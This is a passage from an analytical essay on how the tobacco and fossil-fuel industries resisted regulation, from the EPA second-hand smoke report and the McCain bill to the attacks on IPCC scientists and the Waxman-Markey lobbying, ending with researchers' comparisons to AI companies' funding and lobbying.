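On 7 January 1993, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) issued a report that classified second-hand smoke as a known human carcinogen and attributed to it about 3,000 lung cancer deaths a year among American nonsmokers. Congress had given the agency no power to regulate indoor air, but employers and city councils could cite the report when they banned smoking, and such bans reduced sales.

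In April 1991, long before the EPA's report on second-hand smoke appeared, the Tobacco Institute's executive committee approved a plan to prevent its release, according to *The Tobacco Industry's Role in the 16 Cities Study*. The companies lobbied the first Bush administration to order new standards for how agencies assess risk, which would have delayed the report, and to move responsibility for second-hand smoke to the federal workplace safety agency. *The tobacco industry's political efforts to derail the EPA report on ETS* (Muggli, Hurt and Repace, 2004) describes these efforts and concludes that some failed. Pressure from Thomas Bliley, a Republican congressman from Virginia, was more effective. Bliley and his staff cooperated with tobacco lawyers and executives, and accused the EPA of improper procedure.

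Landman and Glantz put the resulting delay at two and a half years, until December 1992. That is about the whole period since Bliley's letter to the agency in June 1990, so the estimate allows little time for what ordinary scientific review would have taken anyway. The EPA also never published a companion volume that contained Glantz's estimate of heart disease deaths.

After the report was published, Philip Morris attacked it both openly and through a front group, an organisation that appears independent of the company behind it. The open attack included newspaper advertisements in the summer of 1994. Philip Morris (1994) reprinted a critical article by Jacob Sullum, an editor at the libertarian magazine *Reason*, and asked why the EPA had left out a large American study that found no statistically significant link with lung cancer overall. Readers could see who had paid for the advertisements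 and judge the argument accordingly. The question was fair, but a single study without a significant result cannot refute a body of research that points the other way.

Philip Morris created a front group, The Advancement of Sound Science Coalition (TASSC), with the help of the public relations firm APCO, and had it present itself as a grassroots organisation of scientists and policymakers, according to UCSF (2001). The company wanted TASSC to criticise weak science on many subjects, so that second-hand smoke would be one example among others and companies from other industries would join. An APCO plan quoted in DeSmog's *The Advancement of Sound Science Coalition (TASSC)* gave the purpose as preparing a "grassroots mobilization effort" that would help Philip Morris nationally and in chosen states.

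APCO planned to introduce the coalition market by market, choosing places with credible local members, sympathetic industries and a local example of harm from "unsound science". Philip Morris's European and Latin American divisions also wanted it to brief foreign reporters in Washington.

In Europe, Philip Morris promoted "Good Epidemiology Practices", standards that the American chemical industry had first proposed. Ong and Glantz (2001) argue in *Constructing “Sound Science” and “Good Epidemiology”* that the version the company wanted would have made it impossible to conclude that second-hand smoke caused disease. If regulators agreed to ignore any exposure that did not at least double the risk of an illness, for example, they would have to disregard second-hand smoke, which raises a nonsmoker's risk of lung cancer by much less than that, however many studies found the same result. Yet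 a small increase in risk causes many deaths if millions of people are exposed. Much of the rest of such a code can be ordinary good practice, which makes the code hard to oppose.

In June 1993, Philip Morris, RJ Reynolds and several businesses in tobacco growing, leaf dealing and vending sued the EPA in North Carolina over its report on secondhand smoke. They argued that the agency had chosen its conclusion arbitrarily, ignored its own guidelines and failed to consult industry as the law required. In July 1998, Judge William Osteen largely agreed. He found that the agency had unlawfully left the tobacco industry off an advisory committee, and that it might "very possibly" have reached different conclusions had the industry been represented. He struck out the report's first six chapters and its appendices.

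In December 2002, the Fourth Circuit appeals court overturned that decision in *Flue-Cured Tobacco Cooperative v. EPA*. Companies may challenge a federal agency's action only if it has direct legal consequences. The report had none, because Congress had forbidden the EPA to regulate under the law that authorized the report, so the lower court should not have heard the case. Muggli and colleagues write that the ruling "fully vindicated" the report, but the judges did not assess the science. The Washington Legal Foundation's *Flue-Cured Tobacco Cooperative Stabilization Corp. v. EPA* raises the problem that if a government label can badly damage a business and no court may review it, the business has no remedy when the label is wrong.

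The industry's defenders still cite Osteen's criticisms. In *Defending legitimate epidemiologic research*, James Enstrom, an epidemiologist who has received tobacco industry funding, cites them and accuses Glantz of being an activist who smears scientists he disagrees with. Glantz's activism is a reason to check his papers on the industry carefully, but it does not account for invoices and memos that the companies wrote themselves.

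The lawsuit kept a court judgment against the report in force for more than four years, although it did not remove the classification. In 2006, a different federal judge ruled against the companies in a racketeering case and ordered them to publish corrections on several subjects, including the health effects of second-hand smoke. Appeals delayed the corrections until November 2017, according to *Exposure to Court-Ordered Tobacco Industry Antismoking Advertisements Among US Adults*.

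### The regulator: David Kessler at the FDA

David Kessler, who led the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) from 1990 to 1997, tried to regulate tobacco directly, which the EPA could not do. His agency reasoned that nicotine is a drug and cigarettes are devices for delivering it, so the laws it already enforced would cover them. In August 1996, with President Clinton's support, the FDA issued a rule that banned sales to anyone under 18, required shops to check young buyers' ages, and restricted vending machines and advertising that reached children.

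The companies sued before the rule took full effect. Judge Osteen heard the case first and ruled in 1997 that the FDA could regulate tobacco products but not their advertising. That ruling, a year before he ruled against the EPA, suggests that he did not simply favour the industry. The appeals court reversed him, and in March 2000 the Supreme Court decided for the companies, five to four. The majority reasoned that if the FDA had authority over cigarettes, it would have to ban them because they are so dangerous, and that Congress, which had passed several tobacco laws, had plainly never intended a ban.

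Money mattered because it paid for years of litigation, which any large company can afford. But the tobacco companies won on a close question of law, and four justices agreed with Kessler. He had already left office for a post at Yale, and the ruling did not depend on discrediting him.

The companies then tried to influence the advice that future regulators would receive. The FDA had asked the Institute of Medicine, a body of independent experts, to study products that claim to reduce the harm of smoking. *Tobacco Company Efforts to Influence* reports that Philip Morris asked to take part, citing Canadian expert committees that had included industry scientists, and that the institute invited the companies to share information. The companies used lawyers and consultants to prepare what their scientists told the committee, and were satisfied with its report. This kind of influence is harder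 to detect than a front group, and also harder to condemn, because the committee had good reason to want the companies' technical knowledge.

*Prevalence of Cigarette Advertising and Other Promotional Strategies* notes that in 2009 Congress gave the FDA the authority that the court had said it lacked. The companies had delayed federal regulation by 13 years, counting from Kessler's rule. Philip Morris, the largest of them, supported the law and helped write its terms, while its main competitors opposed it.

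### The bill: Senator McCain's legislation of 1998

While the courts considered Kessler's rule, the companies tried to settle their legal problems in one agreement. In 1997, they offered state attorneys general $368 billion and limits on their advertising in return for protection from lawsuits. Congress had to approve the agreement. John McCain, an Arizona Republican who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, wrote the bill, and his committee approved it 19 to 1.

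By then the price of the deal had risen to $516 billion, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Back to Court Cases on Tobacco*. The newspaper's *Defeat of Tobacco Bill* adds that the committee replaced immunity with an $8 billion yearly limit on damages, gave the FDA more control than the companies had expected and raised the price of a pack by $1.10. The companies said the bill would bankrupt them and withdrew their support.

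They then paid for a national advertising campaign that described the bill as a huge tax increase and hardly defended smoking. Estimates of its cost vary:

| Estimate | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| Up to $50 million | News reports of the companies' plans in April 1998, cited in the Los Angeles Times' *Industry Executives Predict Legislative Victory* |
| $40 million, by five companies | Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids' *Tobacco-Free Kids Files FEC…* (1998), from a group that supported the bill |
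| $100 million, "so I am told" | McCain in the Senate on 12 June, in the Congressional Record (1998) |

The first two figures are close enough to suggest a range of $40 million to $50 million. McCain was repeating hearsay. Even the lower figure was four times what insurers had spent on the "Harry and Louise" advertisements against Clinton's health plan in 1993. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce also ran advertisements attacking the private lawyers who would profit from the bill, according to California Healthline's *TOBACCO*. Health groups answered on a smaller scale. One of their advertisements thanked McCain for "putting kids first", according to the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids' *New Ad Challenges False Tobacco Ad…*.

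The Senate debated the bill for a month. Voteview's *Key Vote 105th Congress > Senate > Vote 459* records that on 17 June, 57 senators voted to end debate and 42 voted against. Supporters needed 60. The Senate then voted 53 to 46 to send the bill back to committee under a budget rule. California Healthline reported that the only Democrats to vote against ending debate were Wendell Ford of Kentucky and Charles Robb of Virginia, both from tobacco states. The other 40 opponents were Republicans.

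McCain thought the advertisements had worked, and told the Monitor that callers to talk shows would "parrot the ads". But a "tax and spend" message would have appealed to many Republican senators without any advertising. The bill was also being used to advance other causes, such as compensation for tobacco farmers. Senators disagreed about how to provide it, and one plan would have cost $28.5 billion over 25 years. Democracy Now!'s *Tobacco Industry Continues to Thrive*, which was hostile to the companies, blamed conservative opposition and election-year politics as well as the campaign. The bill fell only three votes short, so any of these factors could have been decisive. The companies' decision to withdraw could also have been decisive, because it meant that a payment they had agreed to became a tax they opposed.

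The companies also offered political protection to senators who sided with them. On the day of the vote, Mitch McConnell of Kentucky told a private meeting of Republican senators that the industry would run television advertisements supporting those who voted to kill the bill, according to a news article attached to a complaint in the files of the FEC (1998). The Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids, which filed the complaint, called such advertisements illegal expenditures. The law was stricter then, 12 years before *Citizens United*. This promise resembled Public First's promise to support sponsors of AI bills, except that it rewarded senators for blocking a law.

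Voters did not visibly punish McCain. Arizona re-elected him by a wide margin that November, the same month the companies signed their settlement with the states. The settlement gave the FDA none of the powers in his bill.

### The sponsor: Mike Synar's defeat in 1994

Mike Synar, a Democrat who represented eastern Oklahoma in the House for 16 years, is the closest parallel in tobacco politics to a sponsor of AI safety legislation whom the industry wants out of office. He wrote the 1992 Synar Amendment, which requires every state to ban tobacco sales to people under 18 and to enforce the ban. States must inspect shops without warning and can lose federal money for addiction treatment if too many shops fail.

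Synar lost a Democratic primary runoff in September 1994 to Virgil Cooper, a 71-year-old retired school principal with little money of his own. Cooper then lost the general election to Tom Coburn, a Republican. Synar's admirers have often described his defeat as revenge by the interests he had offended.

Tobacco was only one of those interests. Synar had voted for gun control, and the National Rifle Association, which had members who voted in his district, campaigned against him. He had also tried for years to raise the fees that ranchers pay to graze cattle on federal land, which gave ranchers across the West an immediate financial reason to want him gone. Cigarette companies had fewer natural supporters in eastern Oklahoma and, like other companies before *Citizens United*, could not use treasury money to call for his defeat.

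Local politics could account for much of the rest. Synar was more liberal than many of his constituents, and he had already needed a runoff to survive his primary in 1992. President Clinton was unpopular in Oklahoma, and Democrats lost the House in November. The gun lobby's opposition could explain Synar's defeat at least as well as tobacco money could. Attributing the defeat to the tobacco industry would require separating the effect of its money from that of the gun lobby's and the ranchers', and then showing that it moved votes he would otherwise have kept.

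His defeat did not undo his law. *Comparing effects of tobacco use prevention modalities* reports that the share of young smokers who said they bought their cigarettes in shops fell from 40 percent in 1997 to 9 percent in 2010. The effect on youth smoking was much smaller, perhaps a 2 percent reduction, because many young people got cigarettes from friends, relatives or strangers instead.

### Contributions and votes

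All of these episodes involve legislators who helped the industry and also received its money or represented places that depended on it. Researchers have studied whether the money changed how legislators voted. Glantz and Michael Begay studied the California legislature in the early 1990s, and Fred Monardi and Glantz later extended the work to six states. Both teams scored each legislator's position on tobacco control and compared the scores with contributions from the industry. Douglas Luke and Melissa Krauss compared contributions with recorded votes in Congress. All three studies found that legislators who received more tobacco money tended to side with the industry more often, and Luke and Krauss found this in both parties. Landman and Glantz write that such research "established" the influence of contributions.

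Contributions may predict votes only because companies give to legislators who already agree with them. If a company gave $5,000 to every legislator who opposes tobacco taxes and nothing to anyone else, its contributions would predict votes on those taxes perfectly, even if the money changed nobody's mind.

Glantz and his colleagues knew of this problem and estimated the influence in both directions at once. In simplified form, let *v* be how far a legislator supports the industry and *m* the money received:

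*v* = *a* + *b* × *m* + other influences on the vote

*m* = *c* + *d* × *v* + other influences on giving

Here *b* measures how much money changes votes, and *d* how much friendly votes attract money. A plain comparison of *m* with *v* mixes the two. To separate them, researchers need something that changes how much a legislator receives but has no other connection with his vote, and the estimate is only as good as the assumption that no such connection exists. A leadership post may not qualify, even though donors give more to leaders, because leaders also answer to their party, which can affect how they vote on tobacco. Part of the party's influence would then appear in *b*.

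The figures that campaigners cite do not show whether tobacco money changed votes. After the vote on the McCain tobacco bill, the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids calculated that the 42 senators who voted against ending debate had accepted nearly four times as much tobacco money in their most recent elections as those who voted to end it. CancerNetwork's *Senate Fails to Bring McCain Tobacco Control Bill to a Vote* reported that the bill's supporters accused the industry of buying votes. But the same ratio would be likely if the industry had only rewarded senators who were already on its side, because nearly all of the 42 were Republicans, a party that the companies favoured and that disliked new taxes, and some came from states where tobacco was a major crop.

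*Cannabis industry campaign expenditures in Colorado, 2005–2021*, a study of a different industry, compared contributions that legislators received before the 2017–18 session with their votes during it. This timing helps a little in judging whether money influences votes, because the later votes cannot have attracted the earlier money. Each $10,000 was associated with a rise of 0.457 points in support for the industry's position, on a scale from −1 to 1. For money from consultants with cannabis clients, the rise was 1.432 points, more than two-thirds of the scale. It would be surprising if money alone caused so large an effect. Donors may have known in advance which legislators agreed with them, since candidates say what they think about cannabis, or tobacco, before anyone votes.

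## Fossil-fuel companies against climate scientists, officials and legislators

In 1989, oil, coal, electricity and car companies joined other industries in the Global Climate Coalition, which opposed limits on greenhouse gases. Governments that wanted such limits relied on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), a United Nations body that reviews climate research. In 1996, the coalition accused one of the panel's leading authors of misconduct, and in 2001 the oil company ExxonMobil asked the White House about replacing the panel's chair. Companies spent far more in 2009 and 2010, when Congress considered a climate bill that had a real chance of becoming law.

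### Ben Santer and the 1995 report

Ben Santer, a scientist at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, led the writing of Chapter 8 of the IPCC's second major report, on whether human activity had already changed the climate. In November 1995, governments agreed on a summary of the report, which included the finding of "a discernible human influence on global climate", a conclusion the panel had never reached before. Edwards and Schneider (1997) note in *The 1995 IPCC Report* that caveats made up three-quarters of the paragraph containing the phrase.

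In May 1996, just before the full report came out, the coalition circulated a nine-page memo, "The IPCC: Institutionalized 'Scientific Cleansing'". In it, the coalition compared an October draft of Chapter 8 with the final version and claimed that the authors had rewritten the chapter without permission in order to hide scientific doubts. The coalition gave both versions to a trade newspaper, *Energy Daily*, which ran the story on 22 May. It also sent the memo to Congress and the White House, according to *Hot Politics*, a Competitive Enterprise Institute article that repeated the accusation.

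The most prominent attack came on 12 June from Frederick Seitz, a physicist and former president of the National Academy of Sciences who had advised the cigarette company RJ Reynolds on medical research. *A Major Deception on Global Warming* (Seitz, 1996), published in the Wall Street Journal, called the changes a "disturbing corruption of the peer-review process". Seitz had not attended the panel's meetings and did not contact Santer before publishing.

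Santer did change the chapter after governments met in Madrid in November. Under the IPCC's rules, governments approve a report's summary line by line but only "accept" the chapters behind it, trusting the authors to respond properly to reviewers. Reviewers and delegates had asked for clearer wording in Chapter 8. They also wanted Santer to remove its concluding summary, because no other chapter had a summary at both ends. John Houghton, who co-chaired the working group, authorised the changes. Santer made them in early December, and the full panel accepted the report in Rome later that month. None of the 96 countries represented in Madrid supported the coalition's complaint.

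Santer and his colleagues replied that the rules had required them to make the changes. Edwards and Schneider examined the rules and found that they neither allowed nor prohibited changes after a chapter had been accepted. The coalition had therefore found a gap in the procedure, but not a violation. Schneider had signed a public letter defending Santer, so he had no reason to invent this concession.

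The coalition also had a point about the wording. The October draft's answer to the question of when scientists would be able to attribute climate change to humans beyond doubt was "We do not know." The final version instead said that some scientists thought the uncertainties ruled out any answer, others thought they had already detected a significant change, and few would claim that its cause was completely certain. In *Revisions to Chapter 8*, an email to his fellow authors, Santer (1996) complained that *Energy Daily* had stopped quoting before the passage on what remained uncertain. He added that the chapter still had more than four and a half pages on uncertainty, and that the October draft had already concluded that the evidence pointed towards a human influence.

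The journal *Nature* judged the coalition's analysis politically motivated and generally false, but thought the changes might have subtly favoured the report's conclusions. That criticism of the editing is reasonable, and much less serious than Seitz's allegation of fraud.

About 40 IPCC scientists and officials signed Santer's reply to Seitz. The Wall Street Journal cut parts of the reply, according to Santer's note on *Open Letter to Ben Santer*. The American Meteorological Society also defended him, and the IPCC's chairman, Bert Bolin, called the allegations "completely unjustified", according to Climate Files' *1996 GCC “The IPCC*, a collection of documents that Santer supplied.

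The attack failed to stop the policy change the coalition feared. On 17 July, the American official Tim Wirth announced that the United States would support binding limits on emissions, and he quoted the IPCC report at length. Santer and Wigley (1996) claimed in *Reply to Seitz letter* that the controversy had brought the report more readers. But Santer spent most of that summer answering the charges instead of doing research. The amount the coalition spent is not public, but a memo and some letters cost little to produce, and Santer had to give dozens of interviews to answer them.

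### The 1998 communications plan

In December 1997, governments adopted the Kyoto Protocol, which set binding emissions limits for industrial countries. A plan to turn American opinion against it leaked the following April. The American Petroleum Institute, the oil industry's main trade association, had brought together a team that included staff from Exxon, Chevron, the electricity company Southern and several conservative think tanks, as well as the head of TASSC, Philip Morris's front group.

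The team defined victory as the point at which ordinary citizens and journalists recognised uncertainties in climate science, and supporters of Kyoto appeared "out of touch with reality". It proposed to recruit and train five scientists who had not been prominent in the debate, and put them in front of journalists. The budget had three parts:

| Proposed work | Budget |
|---|---|
| Media campaign | $600,000, plus the cost of advertising |
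| A centre to supply scientific material to politicians, journalists and others | $5 million over at least two years |
| Outreach to Congress, state officials and schools | $300,000 |

These sums total $5.9 million, excluding advertising. The institute described the plan as a proposal, and there is no public evidence that companies paid for the centre or trained the five scientists. The leak may have made the plan too embarrassing to carry out as written.

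Similar work did go ahead. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, later calculated that ExxonMobil gave nearly $16 million to 43 organisations between 1998 and 2005, including some whose staff had helped draft the plan. Those organisations also worked on other subjects, and an oil company could have supported them without any plan. The campaign cannot be credited with keeping the United States out of the Kyoto Protocol, because the Senate had already voted 95 to 0 in July 1997 against any treaty that set limits for rich countries but not for developing ones.

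### The memo about Robert Watson

Robert Watson, a British atmospheric scientist, succeeded Bolin as the IPCC's chair. On 6 February 2001, less than three weeks after George W. Bush became president, the ExxonMobil lobbyist Randy Randol faxed a memo to the White House Council on Environmental Quality. Randol had worked on the 1998 plan.

The memo asked, "Can Watson be replaced now at the request of the U.S.?" According to The New York Times, it accused him of using leaked drafts to advance a "personal agenda". Climate Files' *2001 ExxonMobil’s Randol Memo to White House on IPCC Team* records that the memo also asked whether several Clinton administration officials, including the climate scientist Michael MacCracken, had been "removed from their positions of influence", and that it recommended delaying work on the panel's next report. An ExxonMobil spokesman later said that the company had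 sent the memo but that none of its employees had written it.

The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, obtained the memo through a freedom of information request and published it in April 2002. By then, the administration had decided not to support Watson for a second term. Brown (2002) reported in the Guardian that the United States had put forward other candidates, which forced the first contested election for the post. Later that month in Geneva, governments chose Rajendra Pachauri of India over Watson by 76 votes to 49.

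The memo proves that ExxonMobil had a direct channel to the White House and asked about removing Watson, but not that the administration acted because the company asked. Fourteen months passed between the fax and the election, and no reply accepting the suggestion has been published. Bush had rejected the Kyoto Protocol in March 2001 and had his own reasons to want a less outspoken chair. The New York Times reported that other energy lobbyists and some Republican officials had also accused Watson of bias.

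NRDC's evidence on timing is more suggestive. Its *ExxonMobil, Bush Administration Succeed in Ousting Top Global Warming Scientist* says that the administration announced its decision immediately after private talks with oil, electricity and car lobbyists. Even so, the United States had only one vote in Geneva, and many developing countries had reason to prefer an Indian chair.

The memo's other suggestions had mixed results. It recommended involving Harlan Watson, a Republican congressional aide (no relation to Robert Watson), in the climate negotiations. Bush later made him the lead negotiator, though a Republican president might well have chosen someone like him anyway. MacCracken, by contrast, was still writing from the government's climate research office in September 2002. *Michael MacCracken's 2002 letter to the ExxonMobil board of directors* told the company that it was on the wrong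 side of history. The letter was on the office's letterhead, but that doesn't show how much influence he still had.

ExxonMobil may have hoped that a new chair would soften the IPCC's findings, but in 2007, under Pachauri, the panel concluded with more than 90 percent confidence that human emissions had caused most of the recent warming.

### Lobbying over the Waxman-Markey bill

The American Clean Energy and Security Act, known as Waxman-Markey after the two House Democrats who wrote it, would have set a falling limit on most American greenhouse gas emissions. Companies would have needed permits to emit and could have traded those permits, a system known as cap and trade. The bill aimed to cut emissions from their 2005 level by 17 percent by 2020 and 83 percent by 2050. The House passed it 219 to 212 in June 2009, according to Drexel University's *Fossil Fuel Industries*. The Senate abandoned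 its version in July 2010 without a vote.

Brulle (2018), in *The climate lobby*, estimated how much organisations spent lobbying Congress about climate change. He searched federal lobbying reports for terms such as "global warming", "cap and trade" and "fuel economy". If a tenth of a sector's reports in a given year contained such a term, he counted a tenth of its lobbying spending that year as climate lobbying. This is a rough measure, because a report that mentions climate once counts as much as one that deals with nothing else.

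| Congress | Climate lobbying (2016 dollars) | Climate bills introduced | Hearings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2001–02 | $58.1 million | 64 | 18 |
| 2003–04 | $57.7 million | 80 | 7 |
| 2005–06 | $92.5 million | 100 | 20 |
| 2007–08 | $442.8 million | 124 | 157 |
| 2009–10 | $715.5 million | 248 | 107 |
| 2011–12 | $315.3 million | 114 | 41 |
| 2013–14 | $228.9 million | 234 | 53 |
| 2015–16 | $153.8 million | 92 | 51 |

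Lobbying spending followed climate bills' chances of passing more closely than the number of bills. Members of Congress introduced almost as many climate bills in 2013–14 as in 2009–10, but lobbying spending was less than a third as high because a divided government was unlikely to pass any of them.

From 2000 to 2016, organisations spent more than $2 billion on climate lobbying, or 3.9 percent of all federal lobbying spending. Electricity companies spent the most, at $554 million, followed by fossil-fuel companies at $370 million and transport companies at $252 million. (Brulle dates these sector totals from 2006, but their percentages fit the full period from 2000.) Together with general business associations, these three sectors outspent environmental groups and renewable energy companies by about ten to one.

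That ratio doesn't mean that opponents of climate bills had ten times as much money as supporters, because companies in the same industry took different sides. Electricity companies that relied on natural gas expected to gain from Waxman-Markey and lobbied for it, while those that relied on coal lobbied against it. Some companies belonged to both a coalition that supported climate legislation and one that opposed it. Brulle cites a study by Grumbach that interprets this as hedging by companies that preferred no law but wanted to influence the details in case one passed. Brulle did not try to measure whether lobbying worked, and he noted that the House passed Waxman-Markey despite the imbalance in spending.

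### How Meng and Rode estimated the effect

In 2019, the economists Kyle Meng and Ashwin Rode estimated that corporate lobbying had reduced the bill's chance of becoming law by 13 percentage points. They first had to work out which companies would gain or lose from the bill. Meng explains in *Political lobbying and climate policy* that they used share prices and a betting market because a company's public position might be misleading.

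An online exchange called Intrade sold a contract that paid out if a cap-and-trade law passed by the end of 2010. If a contract worth $1 cost 40 cents, bettors thought the law had about a 40 percent chance. Meng (2014), in *Forecasting the Cost to Firms of Climate Policy*, had already developed a way to combine these prices with share prices. In simplified form:

percentage change in share price = *γ* × change in the law's chances + normal market movement + noise

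Here *γ* is the percentage by which the company's value would change if the law went from impossible to certain. Suppose the law's chances rise by 10 points and a company's shares fall 0.3 percent more than the market's normal movement would explain. Then *γ* is −3 percent, and a company worth $10 billion would expect to lose $300 million from the law. (These figures are invented.)

Meng and Rode then compared what each company had at stake with what it spent on lobbying, using a model in which companies lobby for their own benefit. In such models, a company keeps spending until another dollar would bring less than a dollar of expected benefit. If the company in the example stops there, its last dollar should have changed the law's chances by about one in 300 million. Economists can therefore infer how well lobbying works from how much companies choose to spend, without seeing any legislator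 change a vote.

The two economists found that companies expecting losses lobbied more effectively than those expecting gains. *Climate Undermined by Lobbying* (Fernandez, 2019) reports that, in their model, all the lobbying combined reduced the bill's chances from 55 to 42 percent, a fall of 13 percentage points. They estimated that the bill would have prevented $467 billion in climate damage, and 13 percent of that is about $60 billion. This is an expected cost, averaged over cases in which the bill would have passed without lobbying and cases in which it would have failed anyway. *Lobbying against key US climate regulation 'cost society $60bn', study finds* (Gabbatiss, 2019) describes the fall in the bill's chances as 13 percent, which would be only about 7 points from a starting chance of 55 percent.

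The companies with the largest lobbying totals were not all in the fossil-fuel business. Contrary Magazine's *The Lobbying Against One Bill Cost All Of Us $60 Billion* listed these as the biggest spenders on each side:

| Expected to lose from the bill | Lobbying | Expected to gain from the bill | Lobbying |
|---|---|---|---|
| FedEx | $35.8 million | General Electric | $53.7 million |
| Boeing | $27.7 million | PG&E | $49.7 million |
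| American Electric Power | $14.1 million | Chevron | $18.0 million |

These sums probably include lobbying on other subjects, so a company's total may not show how hard it fought the climate bill. FedEx, for example, was also fighting a proposal that would have made it easier for its drivers to unionize.

The method also depends on the betting market. Only 143 people traded the contract, for a total of about $190,000, and two of them accounted for a large share of the trading. Meng tested whether these two had distorted his results and found no sign of it. He also assumed that changes in the law's chances did not coincide with other news that affected the same companies, such as news about alternative climate policies. That assumption is safest on days with major political events, but there are too few of those days to give a precise estimate.

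Meng and Rode's conclusion depends most on the difference in effectiveness between the two sides' lobbying. Supporters and opponents spent comparable amounts, so if their money had been equally effective, much of its effect would have cancelled out. In his 2014 paper, Meng found equal returns to lobbying for companies that expected to gain and those that expected to lose. Meng and Rode later found a difference but couldn't explain it. Opponents may have organised better, or blocking a bill may be easier than passing one.

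The study covered only publicly traded companies, which accounted for about 86 percent of the spending. It left out advocacy groups and private companies such as Koch Industries, an oil-refining conglomerate whose owners were prominent opponents of climate regulation. It also could not fully separate the effect of lobbying from the effects of other events that hurt the bill. Senator Edward Kennedy died in August 2009, and Democrats lost their 60-vote majority when a Republican won his seat in January. President Obama put health care first, and Lindsey Graham, the bill's main Republican ally in the Senate, withdrew his support in April 2010.

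The 13-point figure is best read as rough evidence that lobbying mattered. It doesn't show that lobbying killed the bill, because in the model the bill had a 45 percent chance of failing even if no company had lobbied.

### Bob Inglis's primary defeat

Bob Inglis, a Republican congressman from South Carolina, voted against Waxman-Markey but introduced an alternative in 2009 that would have taxed carbon emissions and used the revenue to cut payroll taxes. In June 2010, he lost a primary runoff to Trey Gowdy, a local prosecutor, with about 29 percent of the vote.

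Industry-funded groups had helped make climate policy politically risky for Republicans. Americans for Prosperity, an issue nonprofit founded by Charles and David Koch, the main owners of Koch Industries, asked candidates across the country to pledge to oppose any climate law that raised the government's total revenue. Inglis's proposal would not have violated the pledge's wording, because he would have returned the money through tax cuts. But the group also supported the Tea Party rallies where conservative voters denounced all climate legislation. Campaign-finance reports generally do not count rallies and pledges as spending against a particular candidate, so there is no reliable total for what energy interests spent to defeat Inglis.

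Inglis has said that his position on climate did him more lasting damage with conservatives than anything else. Conservatives also had other reasons to reject him. He voted for the 2008 bank bailout, opposed sending more troops to Iraq in 2007, and supported a formal rebuke of Joe Wilson, a fellow South Carolina Republican who had shouted "You lie!" at Obama. He also told constituents to turn off the conservative television host Glenn Beck.

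Other Republicans' results suggest that the carbon tax alone would not have cost him his seat. Jeff Flake of Arizona, who co-sponsored the same bill but had voted against the bailout, easily won his 2010 primary and later became a senator. Utah Republicans denied Senator Bob Bennett renomination in May 2010, largely because he had supported the bailout. Of the eight House Republicans who had voted for Waxman-Markey, seven sought their party's nomination for a seat in Congress in 2010 and six won it, though most of the six came from moderate districts or states where the vote was less of a liability.

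Inglis lost by more than 40 points, which also makes it unlikely that any one group's money decided the race. More plausibly, the industry made his position harder to defend by spending years shaping conservative voters' views on climate change. That influence would be very difficult to measure in a single district.

Some Republicans became more cautious about climate policy. Mark Kirk of Illinois, one of the eight House Republicans who voted for Waxman-Markey, said he would oppose it in the Senate when he sought a nomination there. He changed his position before Inglis lost, so Inglis's defeat cannot explain the change. After 2010, House Republicans largely abandoned carbon taxes until Carlos Curbelo of Florida introduced one in 2018. Fear of losing their seats as Inglis had may have contributed, but members also had little reason to propose a tax that their voters and party leaders opposed.

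### Do contributions change votes or reward them?

Members of Congress who receive large contributions from high-emission companies are more likely to vote against climate policy, according to research by Gao and Huang cited in *Corporate Climate Lobbying* (2024). As with tobacco, the contributions may change votes, or donors may choose legislators who already agree with them.

*Oil and gas companies invest in legislators that vote against the environment* (Goldberg, Marlon and colleagues, 2020) uses the timing of votes and contributions to distinguish between the two explanations. It covers oil and gas contributions to members of Congress from 1990 to 2018 and the members' scores from the League of Conservation Voters, an environmental group that rates voting records from 0 to 100. For each of 14 pairs of consecutive elections, it tests whether members' votes predicted later contributions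 and whether contributions predicted later votes, accounting for earlier votes and contributions.

Votes predicted later money in 13 of the 14 tests. On average, a member whose score was 10 points lower received an extra $1,700 from the industry in the next election cycle. The largest difference was $5,400, between 2014 and 2016. Money predicted later votes in only two tests, and on average an extra $10,000 went with a drop of only about a tenth of a point in a member's score. This suggests that the industry mostly rewarded members who already voted its way.

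Rewards can still influence behaviour. If a legislator knows that companies support members who vote their way, she may change her vote before receiving anything. The study would then count the contribution as a reward because it came after the vote. The annual scores also combine many environmental votes, so a contribution that changed one important vote might barely affect a legislator's score.

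Contributions can also influence who sits in Congress, but the study was not designed to detect this. It compared members' behaviour over time, so it included only those who stayed in office for more than one term. If money helps to defeat a legislator such as Inglis, he drops out of the data.

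## What the AI, tobacco and fossil-fuel cases share, and where they differ

Several researchers have argued that technology companies resist regulation with methods cigarette and oil companies used before them. Their evidence is mostly about research funding and public argument, and less about campaigns against legislators, partly because two of the main papers appeared before Leading the Future existed.

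### Who draws the comparison

*The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2021) compared technology companies' research funding with that of cigarette companies. The title alludes to Project Whitecoat, in which Philip Morris looked for European scientists who might testify against rules on second-hand smoke. Abdalla and Abdalla searched for grants, fellowships and jobs that 14 companies, including Google, Facebook and OpenAI, had given to computer science professors at MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Toronto. Among professors who had published on AI ethics and whose funding they could establish, 58 percent had received money directly and 97 percent had had some financial tie, counting even an internship years earlier.

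The percentages leave out professors whose websites gave too little information. Of the 49 ethics professors, 32 had a known tie, one had none and 16 were unclear, so the true share with a tie is between 65 and 98 percent. AI Frontiers' *Smokescreen*, an essay that also compares AI companies with tobacco companies, repeats the 97 percent figure without this qualification.

Even a very high share would show exposure to company money, not its effect. Abdalla and Abdalla say they cannot prove that the companies meant to influence anyone, because no lawsuit has forced the companies to release their files. They also admit that they chose tobacco partly because they hoped the "negative gut reaction" it provokes would make colleagues look harder at their own funding. That reaction may help persuade colleagues, but it isn't evidence about Google.

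In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) examine the argument that governments need more evidence before they act. They describe a "Deny and Delay Playbook" that industries used over tobacco, acid rain, the ozone layer and climate change. Companies promoted biased science to cast doubt on a danger, then said there was not enough evidence to regulate it. To show the resemblance to the AI debate, Casper and colleagues ask readers to guess the sources of three quotations: a cancer doctor's 1965 testimony to Congress about smoking, a 1990 paper against climate action, and the House members' 2024 letter against SB 1047.

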